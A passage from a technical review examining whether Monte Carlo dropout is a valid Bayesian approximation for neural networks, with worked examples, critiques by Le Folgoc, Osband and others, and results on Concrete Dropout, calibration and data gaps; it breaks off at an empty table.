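In the one-weight example with the prior as the target, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at 2, so Z_S is 0.453 and the restricted distribution gives the two points probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The KL divergence from dropout's equal split to this distribution is 0.43, and −log Z_S is 0.79. They add up to the same 1.23 as before, up to rounding.

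When the target is the posterior, the KL term is lower when the points' relative probabilities under q are closer to their relative posterior densities. The other term is lower when the points have higher posterior density. Without it, q could settle where the posterior density is low but the relative values happen to match. But the quasi-KL divergence is not a true measure of distance, since its minimum is −log Z_S instead of zero, and it can be negative.

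Dropout simplifies the objective further because the designer fixes the keep probability p, so the average of log q(w) is the same for every m (unless m is zero and the two points coincide). Minimising the quasi-KL divergence then means maximising the average log posterior density over the masked copies of the weights. At p = 1 there is only one copy, so this gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable setting of the weights.

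This average does not measure the posterior's width. If the posterior for a single weight is a Gaussian centered on 1, the best m is 1, whether the posterior's standard deviation is 0.5 or 0.01. With p = 0.5, q has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. An ordinary variational objective includes an entropy term that trades the spread of q against the fit to the data, but that term has no effect here because p is fixed.

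Hron and colleagues give one example in which the quasi-KL divergence works well. They approximate a Gaussian in many dimensions with one that lies on a lower-dimensional surface through the origin. The best approximation is the one given by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. In two dimensions, with variances of 4 and 1 along the axes, q can match the target perfectly along any line, so the KL term can always be zero. The choice of line then depends on −log Z_S, which is lower along the long axis (0.92) than along the short one (1.61). However, q can freely adjust its variance along the line in this example, which dropout with a fixed keep probability cannot do.

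### A bound on a different quantity

If we replace the ELBO's KL term with the quasi-KL divergence, the log evidence is no longer its upper limit. The new limit is log Z_S, where Z_S now means

the sum over w in S of Pr(D | w) × prior density at w

The evidence is an integral over all possible weights, but this sum covers only the points that dropout can reach. The two also have different units, because a density depends on the scale of the weights.

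Suppose the model predicts y = w × x plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, the prior on w is standard Gaussian, and the only observation is y = 2 at x = 1. The log evidence is −2.27. With p = 0.5, the best m is 1, and the objective based on the quasi-KL divergence is −2.64. This is less than the log evidence, so the objective looks like a lower bound so far.

If we record the input in smaller units, so that x = 10, and shrink the prior standard deviation to 0.1 to compensate, the model makes the same predictions as before and its log evidence is still −2.27. But the prior density at dropout's two points is ten times as high, which raises the objective by log 10, or 2.30, to −0.34, well above the log evidence.

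With a fixed positive s, the objective is a genuine ELBO. At s = 0.001 it is about −8.13 in the first set of units and −5.83 in the second, both below −2.27. But it still scores one of two equivalent models 2.30 higher, so a designer who used it to choose the prior's scale would be responding to an artifact.

Gal had noticed a version of this problem. If we hold s fixed at a very small value and maximise the bound over the prior length-scale l, we get a huge l. For any given amount of data, a small enough s makes the reward for a large l outweigh the likelihood. The weights then shrink to zero and the model predicts the mean of the data for every input.

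People usually choose dropout's prior settings by validation error, whereas researchers who work with Gaussian processes often maximise the ELBO. Hron and colleagues suggest that the change in what the dropout objective bounds may explain the use of validation error. The same defect affects comparisons between widths, because a wider network has more weights and therefore a different constant.

The constants can be enormous. Gal and Ghahramani proposed setting s to about 10⁻³³ so that the noise vanishes in computer arithmetic, which gives log s = −76. Each weight then adds roughly 76 to the KL divergence, so a network with a million weights has an ELBO below about −75 million. By comparison, a classifier that gave every digit a probability of 1/10 on the 60,000 MNIST training images would have a log likelihood of −138,000. The ELBO is still a valid lower bound, but it gives almost no information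 about the evidence.

### Le Folgoc and colleagues' test

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) took the objection further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, concluding that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". They tested MC dropout on a problem where they could calculate the exact posterior. The true function was a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps (radial basis functions), with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations and set the model's noise level to the same value. The model had the same form as the true function, so any error in the posterior came from the approximation.

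With ten weights that dropout can delete, q consists of 2^10 = 1,024 points. Le Folgoc and colleagues compared it with a MAP estimate, a factorised Gaussian (which treats the weights as independent), and Gaussians that can represent correlations to varying degrees. They measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation:

| Approximation | KL from exact posterior |
|---|---|
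| MAP estimate | infinite |
| MC dropout | infinite |
| Factorised Gaussian | 3.19 |
| Gaussian with rank-1 correlations | 1.70 |
| Gaussian with rank-2 correlations | 3.80 |
| Gaussian with rank-4 correlations | 4.25 |
| Gaussian with rank-10 correlations | 0.84 |

The finite scores are a little erratic. The rank-10 family can match the exact posterior almost perfectly, so its score of 0.84 means the optimisation stopped before reaching the best answer. Two of the Gaussians with correlations also did worse than the factorised one. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe all the Gaussian approximations as performing similarly here.

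The infinite score for dropout is less informative than it looks, because any approximation made of finitely many points would get the same score. The table reports the divergence from the posterior to q, which is the reverse of the one that variational inference minimises. This divergence is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to a region that has positive posterior probability. Even 1,024 samples drawn from the exact posterior would have an infinite score, although they would be excellent for most purposes. Their average would typically be within about 1/32 of a posterior standard deviation of the correct mean.

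Le Folgoc and colleagues compare densities at the true weights, where a Gaussian's density is positive. A related complaint is that MC dropout gives the true weights zero probability, since none of the 1,024 points coincides with them, but a Gaussian also gives zero probability to any exact setting of the weights.

The comparison with exact samples only partly defends dropout. As we run more dropout passes, their average converges to the mean of q, which may differ from the posterior mean that exact samples would give. In the example with y = 2 and x = 1, the posterior mean of the weight is 1, but the mean of q is 0.5 however many passes we run.

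### Many modes from one set of weights

Le Folgoc and colleagues make a stronger argument about where the points lie. In the ten-bump problem, the exact posterior is Gaussian, so it has a single peak, but dropout produces 1,024 separate points. They conclude that the many modes are an artifact of the method and give no information about the data.

If the learned weights are (3, 1), dropout can produce four points, which are (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Training can move the first point, but it can't move the other three independently, because they are the first point's projections onto the axes and the origin. In the experiment, ten learned numbers determine the positions of all 1,024 points, and the keep probability determines how probable each one is.

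Real networks often have posteriors with many peaks. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so every peak has copies elsewhere. But deleting units does not produce these copies. The dropout distribution would have many modes whether or not the posterior did, and those modes cannot be moved to match the posterior's peaks. It could not represent a posterior with two peaks away from the axes.

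### Whether dropout changes the model

Le Folgoc and colleagues also argue that dropout is better understood as inference in a different model, where every weight has a random switch, z, which is on with probability p. Dropout finds a single best value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior. A more Bayesian method would use the data to update the switches' probabilities.

This is close to Maeda's reading of dropout. Hron and colleagues mention a similar option for Gaussian dropout, in which only the random multipliers have a posterior and the learned weights become ordinary parameters of the model. They warn that the weights might then overfit, because the KL term no longer regularizes them.

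This reading avoids the singularity, because q and the prior are the same distribution over switches. However, as with Maeda's derivation, the spread of the predictions no longer represents a posterior over the weights. It also represents the posterior over the switches poorly. In the example with y = 2, x = 1 and m = 1, the observation is about 4.5 times as likely with the switch on as with it off. A proper update would raise the probability that the switch is on from 0.5 to 0.82, but MC dropout keeps it at 0.5.

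We cannot determine from the training loss which model is correct. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the switch model also leads to the average loss over masks plus weight decay. The only difference is that the decay lacks the factor p, which the designer can offset by adjusting λ. So "dropout changes the model" is a legitimate interpretation of the algorithm, but not the only one.

In *Deep Insights*, Gal considered replacing the prior on the weights with a spike-and-slab prior, which sets a row of weights to zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a wide Gaussian. This gives the point at zero positive prior probability, but the point at m still has none. Gal derived an approximately optimal q for this prior. It resembles dropout, but it adds Gaussian noise around m and its drop rate depends on the learned weights. Gal describes ordinary dropout only as a proxy for this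 method. The full method was hard to implement because the formula for the drop rate was numerically unstable.

### Whether a crude approximation still counts

The simplest defense of dropout is that it meets the definition of variational inference, which does not require a good family of distributions. A factorised Gaussian ignores every correlation between weights and people still call it Bayesian, so two narrow Gaussians per row qualify too. But meeting the definition establishes very little, as the coin example with a fixed uniform q showed.

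The defense is stronger if it includes the match between dropout's gradients and those of the repaired objective, because that match is a specific mathematical fact about the algorithm.

Later work has mostly kept the noise repair or assumed the equivalence. *BayesDLL* (2023), a paper on a software library for Bayesian deep learning, defines q as two "spiky" Gaussians of negligible width and approximates the KL term as the original derivation does. It generalises the method slightly by letting a deleted weight return to a value other than zero when there is prior information about it. At prediction time the library often uses Gaussian sampling instead of dropout, so the predictions then no longer come from the q fitted in training.

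*Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of methods for engineering problems, states that the dropout loss is equivalent to the variational inference loss when the prior satisfies the KL condition. This is accurate for the gradients, but the KL condition does not make the loss value a useful bound on the evidence.

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise treats MC dropout as a lightweight variational approximation "rather than a non-Bayesian alternative". It also accepts much of what Le Folgoc and colleagues said about the shape of q. It argues that correcting MC dropout's uncertainty estimates after training, as many researchers try to do, cannot overcome the limited range of posteriors that random masks can express.

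## Whether dropout's spread behaves like posterior uncertainty

MC dropout uses the spread of its random passes to measure epistemic uncertainty, but in the simplest regression problem this spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate. It should, because a posterior narrows with more informative data. After ten tosses of a coin, for example, many biases remain plausible, but after ten thousand only a small range does.

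### One weight

Suppose the model predicts y = w × x plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, every input x is 1, and the prior on w is flat. After N observations, the exact posterior on w is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√N, centered on the least-squares estimate ŵ, which here is the mean of the observed y's.

Dropout replaces w with z × m, where z is the weight's mask entry. For one observation, the squared error averaged over the mask is

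p(y − m)² + (1 − p)y²

The second part does not contain m, so training minimises the sum of (y − m)² and arrives at m = ŵ, whatever the value of p. The sampled weight is then ŵ with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its standard deviation is

spread = ŵ × √(p(1 − p))

N does not appear in this formula, so the spread does not reflect how much more accurate m becomes with more data. The table uses ŵ = 2 and p = 0.5, and the last column gives the drop rate at which the spread would equal the posterior's standard deviation.

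| Observations | Exact posterior spread | Dropout spread | Drop rate needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000025 |

In this example, the drop rate that matches the posterior is about 1/(4N) for N data points, so a rate fixed in advance can match it at only one data set size.

### Osband's objection

Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, raised this problem at a 2016 workshop on Bayesian deep learning. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) later stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights, duplicating the data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The average loss is the same for one copy of the data as for a thousand, so the best weights are the same. But in exact Bayesian inference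 each copy would count as new evidence, so a thousand copies would make the posterior in the one-weight example about 32 times narrower.

Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived". It also keeps the weight decay fixed. In the Bayesian derivation the decay is proportional to 1/N, so duplicating the data would weaken it. The trained weights would then grow slightly, and dropout's spread would grow with them when it should shrink. With a standard Gaussian prior, the best m in the one-weight example is Nŵ/(N + 1). If the observations average 2, dropout's spread rises from 0.5 after one observation to almost 1 after many, while the posterior's spread falls from 0.71 towards zero.

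Osband considered agents that learn by trial and error. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one plausible model from its posterior and takes the best action under that model. The agent explores a lot at first, and less as the posterior narrows. With dropout, each draw is one random pass through the network.

Gal and Ghahramani had tried this with a simulated agent that collects rewards in a small two-dimensional world, using a drop rate of 0.1. After a first phase of random moves, the agent took 25 batches of training to reach an average reward above 1. The usual method, which takes the action that looks best except for occasional random ones, took 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to the agent still sampling random moves. One would expect this if the spread does not narrow.

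The results were worse on Atari video games. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports that a dropout agent did worse than the same agent without dropout on all four games tested, and sometimes worse than random play. In Pong, its average score never got above −17 in 50 million steps. The paper's diagnosis was the opposite one, that the agent explored too little because the random passes behaved almost identically, even at a drop rate of 0.5. Both failures can occur when the spread does not depend on the amount of evidence.

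### From one weight to a network

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extended and corrected Osband's workshop analysis. They considered a model whose output is the sum of K weights, each with its own mask entry, and which has to predict a single number from observations with mean ȳ. If every weight has the same value w, the output has mean Kpw and variance Kp(1 − p)w². Its average squared distance from ȳ is

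Kp(1 − p)w² + (Kpw − ȳ)²

This is smallest when w = ȳ/(Kp + 1 − p), which gives

variance = Kp(1 − p)ȳ² / (Kp + 1 − p)²

When K = 1, this reduces to the one-weight result. For large K, the variance is approximately (1 − p)ȳ²/(pK). When p = 0.5 and ȳ = 2, the standard deviation is 1 for one weight, 0.20 for a hundred and 0.02 for ten thousand, regardless of the number of observations. A wide model therefore avoids the large spread of the one-weight example, but only because of its width.

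Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with K = 500 and 3,200 observations averaging 10. They used two data sets, with noise of standard deviation 1 and 10. At a drop rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050 for both, and they measured 0.058 and 0.076. At a drop rate of 0.5, it gives 0.199, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. They attribute the differences to sampling noise, but with a million random passes, sampling noise should be much smaller. Unequal trained weights, which raise the variance, are a more likely cause.

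Dropout's variance of 0.050 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22. The standard error of the mean is 0.018 for the quieter data and 0.18 for the noisier data. So dropout's spread is nearly 13 times too large for the quieter data and, by coincidence, about right for the noisier data.

The formula also makes the spread proportional to the predicted value. If such a model predicts 20 °C, expressing that temperature as 293 K makes the standard deviation about fifteen times as large, although the evidence has not changed. An output bias, which dropout never deletes, removes this effect but can also eliminate the spread. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a multi-layer network on 32,000 noisy observations of a constant. With an output bias, training set the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, so dropout produced no spread. Without the bias, the spread was the same for every input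 and grew with the drop rate.

These larger networks all had 32,000 training examples, so the experiments did not test whether the spread shrinks with more data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied both the amount of data and the width. They trained image classifiers with two hidden layers and a drop rate of 0.5, and made 30 random passes per image. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one pass gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the measure is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero, because the image is ambiguous but the predictions don't differ.

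On MNIST, this measure did fall as the training set grew, so the one-weight result does not carry over unchanged. A non-linear network can respond to more data in ways a single weight can't, such as by making every thinned network confident in the same class. But the measure also fell as the layers got wider. Fellaji and Pennerath expected it to rise, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, though this isn't guaranteed, since the effect of extra width depends on the prior.

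The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to excuse. The uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few images, and it did not change consistently with the amount of data or the network's width. Fellaji and Pennerath then used it to separate CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had not been trained on. This worked worse than guessing for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data. Ensembles of separately trained networks had similar problems, so dropout's random masks cannot be the whole explanation.

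### Concrete Dropout

The natural reply to Osband is to let the data determine the drop rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agreed that a fixed rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which eventually makes it fit the data badly. They treated the rate as part of the approximating distribution q and learned one rate per layer with the same gradient method they used for the weights.

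This requires a term that the usual dropout loss leaves out. In terms of the keep probability p, training minimises

average of −log Pr(y | masked network) + (1/N) Σ_layers [ (p l²/2) ‖M‖² − K H(p) ]

where K is the number of units that the layer's masks can delete, and M, l and H(p) are the learned weights, the prior length-scale and the coin-toss entropy from the original derivation. The entropy term, K H(p), is a constant only while p is fixed. When training adjusts p, this term pulls it towards 0.5, where the entropy is highest.

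The strength of this pull depends on K/N. In a layer of 1,024 units, the entropy term contributes up to 1,024 × 0.693 = 710 nats (units of natural logarithm). That is 71 nats per example with ten training examples, enough to outweigh almost any loss of fit, and 0.07 nats per example with 10,000. The drop rate should therefore start near 0.5 and fall as data accumulate, and it should fall later in a wider layer.

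Gradient methods need a loss that changes smoothly with p, but a mask entry jumps between zero and one. Gal and colleagues first tried an estimator that works with discrete masks and found it too noisy. They then replaced each mask entry with a draw from the Concrete distribution, a smooth approximation of a coin toss:

z = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small "temperature", set to 0.1. If p = 0.8, then u = 0.5 gives z ≈ 0.999999, u = 0.2 gives exactly 0.5, and u = 0.1 gives about 0.0003. Most draws are very close to zero or one, but for a given u, z changes smoothly with p, so training can compute a derivative.

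For linear regression, *Deep Insights* solves the objective without this approximation. *Deep Insights* proves that as the data grow without limit, the best keep probability tends to 1 and q shrinks to a single point (provided that no input is always zero). This answers the objection that dropout never narrows. The rate of narrowing is another matter. In the one-weight example with a standard Gaussian prior, setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

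log[p/(1 − p)] = N²ȳ² / (2(N + 1))

With ȳ = 2, the drop rate is therefore close to e^(2 − 2N) for large N, whereas matching the posterior requires about 1/(4N).

| Observations | Learned drop rate | Spread, learned rate | Spread, p = 0.5 | Exact posterior spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 0.026 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

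After ten observations, the learned spread is about 1,500 times too small. The two-point family causes this because deleting a useful weight worsens the fit by a fixed amount for every observation, and q cannot represent slight uncertainty about the weight's value. In a related footnote, Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

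Networks with many units seem to err in the other direction. Gal and colleagues generated data from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1 and trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned drop rates were near 0.5 in all layers with ten examples and ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 with 10,000. As the data grew, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value.

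An earlier run of this experiment in *Deep Insights* ended with drop rates of 0.1 to 0.2 at 10,000 examples, except in the first layer, where the rate was near zero throughout. The plotted epistemic standard deviation stayed between roughly 0.6 and 1.1. An ordinary straight-line fit to 10,000 such points has a typical standard error of about 0.014. A large network should be less certain than a model that assumes a line, but a spread of around 0.6 still looks far too wide for 10,000 points along a single input.

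The MNIST experiments varied both the amount of training data and the network's width. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, the drop rates fell to zero in the first two layers as the training set grew, and changed relatively little in the last two. When Gal and colleagues increased the number of hidden units instead, the first layer's rate stayed near zero and the others rose steadily, which is the K/N effect. Concrete Dropout adjusts the drop rate to the width the designer chose, but does not adjust the width. It reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as hand-tuned dropout.

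Learning the drop rate also makes exploration easier. When balancing a pendulum on a moving cart, an agent using Concrete Dropout matched the total reward of an earlier agent with a fixed drop rate of 0.1, and its drop rates and epistemic uncertainty both fell as it collected more data.

However, the drop rate with the highest ELBO does not always predict best. *Deep Insights* reports a test in which the ELBO and the test log likelihood broadly agreed on the drop rate when the assumed noise precision was 50 or 20. At a precision of 10, a drop rate of 0.5 gave a higher ELBO than no dropout but a lower test log likelihood. The conflict disappeared when Gal repeated the test with 50 million data points. Gal suggests, as one possible explanation, that the entropy term dominated because there were too few data for the size of the model.

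### Scores on held-out data

Many users care more about good predictions than about the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout on ten regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. They compared MC dropout with an older variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, which maintains an approximate distribution over each weight. The table shows the average log likelihood per test point, where higher is better.

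| Data set | Examples | Variational inference | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 8,192 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.80 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.80 |
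| Protein structure | 45,730 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Song release year | 515,345 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

Dropout had the best score on every data set, although some margins were small. It also had the lowest or joint lowest prediction error on all of them except the yacht data.

These scores depend on the noise level as well as the masks. The drop rates were only 0.05 and 0.005, and Gal and Ghahramani had also tuned the noise precision τ on held-out data. On the Boston data, the same experiment without dropout scored −2.59, well above the older variational method and almost equal to probabilistic backpropagation, even though this network's only uncertainty is a constant noise term. Dropout added 0.13, which is a real improvement, but the comparison mostly shows that a network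 can score well with only a well-tuned noise level.

Training time mattered too. The dropout networks had ten times as many passes through the data as probabilistic backpropagation, because dropout converges slowly. Another tenfold increase raised the score on the energy dataset from −1.99 to −1.72, and a second hidden layer raised it to −1.48. Both gains are much larger than the original lead of 0.05. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) cites a similar case from language modelling, where several years of apparent progress disappeared once researchers tuned all the models adequately.

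Concrete Dropout did not consistently improve these scores. With two hidden layers, it beat hand-tuned dropout on four of nine regression data sets and did worse on five, once by only 0.01. Without the final stage of training that fits the noise precision, it did worse on eight. A deep Gaussian process had the best score on six of the data sets.

For classifiers, a common measure is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 90% has a gap of ten points. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019) measured this error for three image networks in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*. Each cell gives the error in percentage points, first without MC dropout and then with it.

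| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.8 → 4.2 | 3.1 → 1.6 | 3.3 → 1.5 |
| PreResNet164 | 3.1 → 3.4 | 2.4 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| WideResNet28x10 | 2.0 → 2.6 | 2.1 → 1.5 | 2.1 → 2.1 |

MC dropout clearly helped VGG16, the worst calibrated of the three networks. It also helped the other two on house numbers but made them slightly worse on CIFAR-10. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in training, had a lower error than dropout in five of the nine cases, including all three for WideResNet28x10.

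Dropout can give well-calibrated predictions even if it approximates the posterior poorly. Averaging over masks makes predictions less extreme, which improves the calibration of an overconfident network whether or not the masks resemble posterior draws. To test the approximation directly, researchers need a trustworthy posterior for comparison, and they often use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) mentions two earlier studies that compared dropout with such samplers, one on regression and one on classification. It criticizes both for not establishing when accurate, well-calibrated predictions go with a faithful approximation of the posterior.

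### Gaps in the data

The clearest difference between dropout and an exact posterior appears where data are missing. If the training inputs form two separate clusters, a model should usually be less certain between them than inside them. For a network with one hidden layer of rectifier units and dropout on those units, this is impossible. The output is

f(x) = c + Σ_k z_k v_k h(w_k x + b_k)

where h is the rectifier, and the z's are the independent entries of the mask. The variance over masks is therefore

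p(1 − p) Σ_k v_k² h(w_k x + b_k)²

Each squared rectifier is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other, so it is a convex function of x, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex. If the standard deviation is 0.05 at x = −1 and at x = 1, it can't exceed 0.05 anywhere in between. This limit holds for any weights and any keep probability, so neither longer training nor a learned drop rate can remove it. A factorised Gaussian has a similar limitation in such networks.

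Networks with more layers can avoid this limit because the inputs to their later units are random, but in practice they may not. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on a wavy one-dimensional function, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared MC dropout, at a drop rate of 0.15, with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled using a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

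With 15, 50 and 150 training points, the intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. The pattern held across four random starting points. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole but was no more uncertain there than elsewhere. This network had 10,000 training points, while the Gaussian process needed only 500 for a similar fit.

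The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the sampled network used smooth tanh units and the dropout network used rectifiers. The test problems are also small, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before rejecting the method entirely. But a user would want any measure of epistemic uncertainty to pass this test.

Gal and Ghahramani had obtained more encouraging results when predicting beyond the data. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, then used them to predict values for later dates. With rectifier units, the spread grew with distance from the data, as it should. With tanh units, it stayed bounded and was so small that they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two. The one-layer formula suggests that the results differed because a rectifier's output keeps growing as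 the input moves away from the data, and the spread grows with it, whereas a tanh unit's output levels off. This growth can occur even if the network does not represent where the data end, and it would not produce a bulge in the spread within a gap in the data.

An appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), which Osband co-wrote, gives another example with a gap, fitting 20 noisy points with no inputs between 0.6 and 0.8. Dropout's average prediction at 0.75 was far outside the range of the data, and individual passes gave implausibly spiky functions. The authors also complained that dropout was almost certain of the mean when the same input had several very different outputs. That complaint is weaker, because an exact posterior for the mean would become certain too. They concede that other models assuming constant noise could share the problem.

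Their alternative was to train several networks on different random samples of the data and measure uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed. Djupskås and colleagues similarly found that when they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did widen in the gap, because the predictions were similar near the data and diverged elsewhere. The result looked even more like the Bayesian models when they trained the networks without dropout. Both approaches require training several networks, which MC dropout was meant to avoid.

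MC dropout also needs a network trained with dropout. If a network, such as a language model, was trained with a keep probability of 1 throughout, the corresponding q has no spread. One can still apply random masks afterwards, but the size of the spread then depends on a drop rate that was not used in fitting the weights.

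## Why the dropout objective cannot compare networks of different widths

A Bayesian comparison of widths needs the evidence, Pr(D | K), for each width K. At each width, the ELBO equals the log evidence minus the KL divergence from q to the posterior. The ELBOs can therefore replace the log evidence in the comparison only if they keep every term that depends on K and the KL divergence is about the same at each width. Dropout training meets neither condition, and it doesn't need to, because a constant that depends on K doesn't affect training while K is fixed.

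Training could not adjust K anyway, because K is a whole number and gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly. *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez, 2018) gives this as the reason it is hard to choose the number of units in a Bayesian neural network. The paper describes the aim as a model flexible enough to explain the observed data but not so flexible that it could explain anything.

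### The cost of one weight

The derivation of dropout set aside several constants. With a standard Gaussian prior, the largest of them adds

(s² − log s² − 1)/2

nats to the KL divergence for every weight, where s is the width of the narrow Gaussians in q. For small s this is roughly −log s − 1/2, so each extra decimal place of precision costs 2.3 nats per weight. Biases cost the same.

If a network has 10 inputs, increasing its hidden layer from 50 to 100 units adds 500 weights between the inputs and that layer.

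| s | Cost per weight (nats) | Cost of 500 more weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.4 | 3,200 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 15.6 | 7,800 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.3 | 18,200 |
| 10⁻³³ | 75.5 | 37,700 |

With a single output, there are also 50 more outgoing weights and 50 more biases, which raise each figure by a fifth.

Gal and Ghahramani took their value of 10⁻³³ from the rounding error of a high-precision number format. That error is around 10⁻¹⁶ for ordinary 64-bit numbers and 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. By this rule, switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic would reduce the penalty for the wider layer by more than 10,000 nats, although the two networks would make practically the same predictions as before.

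The choice of s can reverse the ranking. If there are 100,000 training examples and the wider network improves the average log likelihood by 0.1 per example, its total log likelihood is 10,000 nats higher. The wider network has the higher ELBO at s = 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁷, and the narrower one has the higher ELBO at 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻³³. With only 500 examples, the same improvement per example adds 50 nats, and the wider network has the higher ELBO only if s is above about 0.7, where the Gaussians are nearly as wide as the prior and the method is no longer dropout.

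*Deep Insights* contains a real example of these constants. For networks with one input, four hidden layers of 1,024 units and 5,000 training examples, Gal plotted ELBOs of about −21,700 per training example. The test log likelihoods of the same networks were between −2.6 and −1.0 per example, so nearly all of the −21,700 must come from the constants. Over all 5,000 examples, that is about 34 nats for each of the network's 3.15 million weights and biases, which is what the formula gives for s near 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, halving the width of every layer would raise the ELBO by about 16,000 per example, more than any change in fit could offset.

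Gal compared drop rates in that experiment, not widths, and for drop rates this constant cancels.

Fixing s by convention would not solve the problem, because its meaning depends on how we write the network. We can apply the factor of √(1/K) to the output, or include it in the outgoing weights, which then have prior variance 1/K. With the same s in both forms, each outgoing weight adds (log K)/2 nats less to the penalty in the second form. For a single output, going from 50 to 100 units therefore increases the penalty by 132 nats less in the second form, although both forms describe the same networks.

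Small algebraic errors also matter when comparing widths. Omitting a factor of one half, as one line of Gal and Ghahramani's appendix does, would double the 37,700 nats. Their Proposition 1 also has a stray log 2π, which lowers the penalty by 0.92 nats per weight, or about 460 nats for 500 weights. Neither error affects training at a fixed width, which may be why they remained in the paper.

Replacing the narrow Gaussians with a grid does not help. The penalty per weight becomes (log 2π)/2 minus the log of the grid spacing. When the spacing equals s, this is 1.42 nats more than the penalty in the Gaussian version.

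### Leaving the constants out

The usual training loss contains none of these constants, so comparing it at different widths removes the penalty for width altogether.

With the same decay strength λ at every width, a network with 100 hidden units can reproduce any network with 50 by setting all the weights and biases of the other 50 units to zero. The two networks have the same error under every mask and the same weight decay. The lowest achievable loss at width 100 is therefore never higher than at width 50. Training may fail to reach that loss, but the objective's minimum is never a reason to choose the narrower network.

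In the Bayesian derivation, the decay on the outgoing weights grows with K, so the copy is no longer free. To see what happens then, consider a model simple enough to solve exactly. Every hidden unit outputs 1 for every input, and only the outgoing weights are unknown, so the output is

f = √(1/K) Σ_k v_k

where each v_k has a standard Gaussian prior. The prior on f is then a standard Gaussian for every K. All widths are the same model of the data, and a sound comparison should score them equally. The table assumes ten observations that average 2, noise of variance 1 and a keep probability of 0.5. It omits terms that are the same at every width.

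| Width | Exact log evidence | Dropout ELBO, s = 10⁻³³ | Dropout ELBO, s = 10⁻³ | Dropout objective without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
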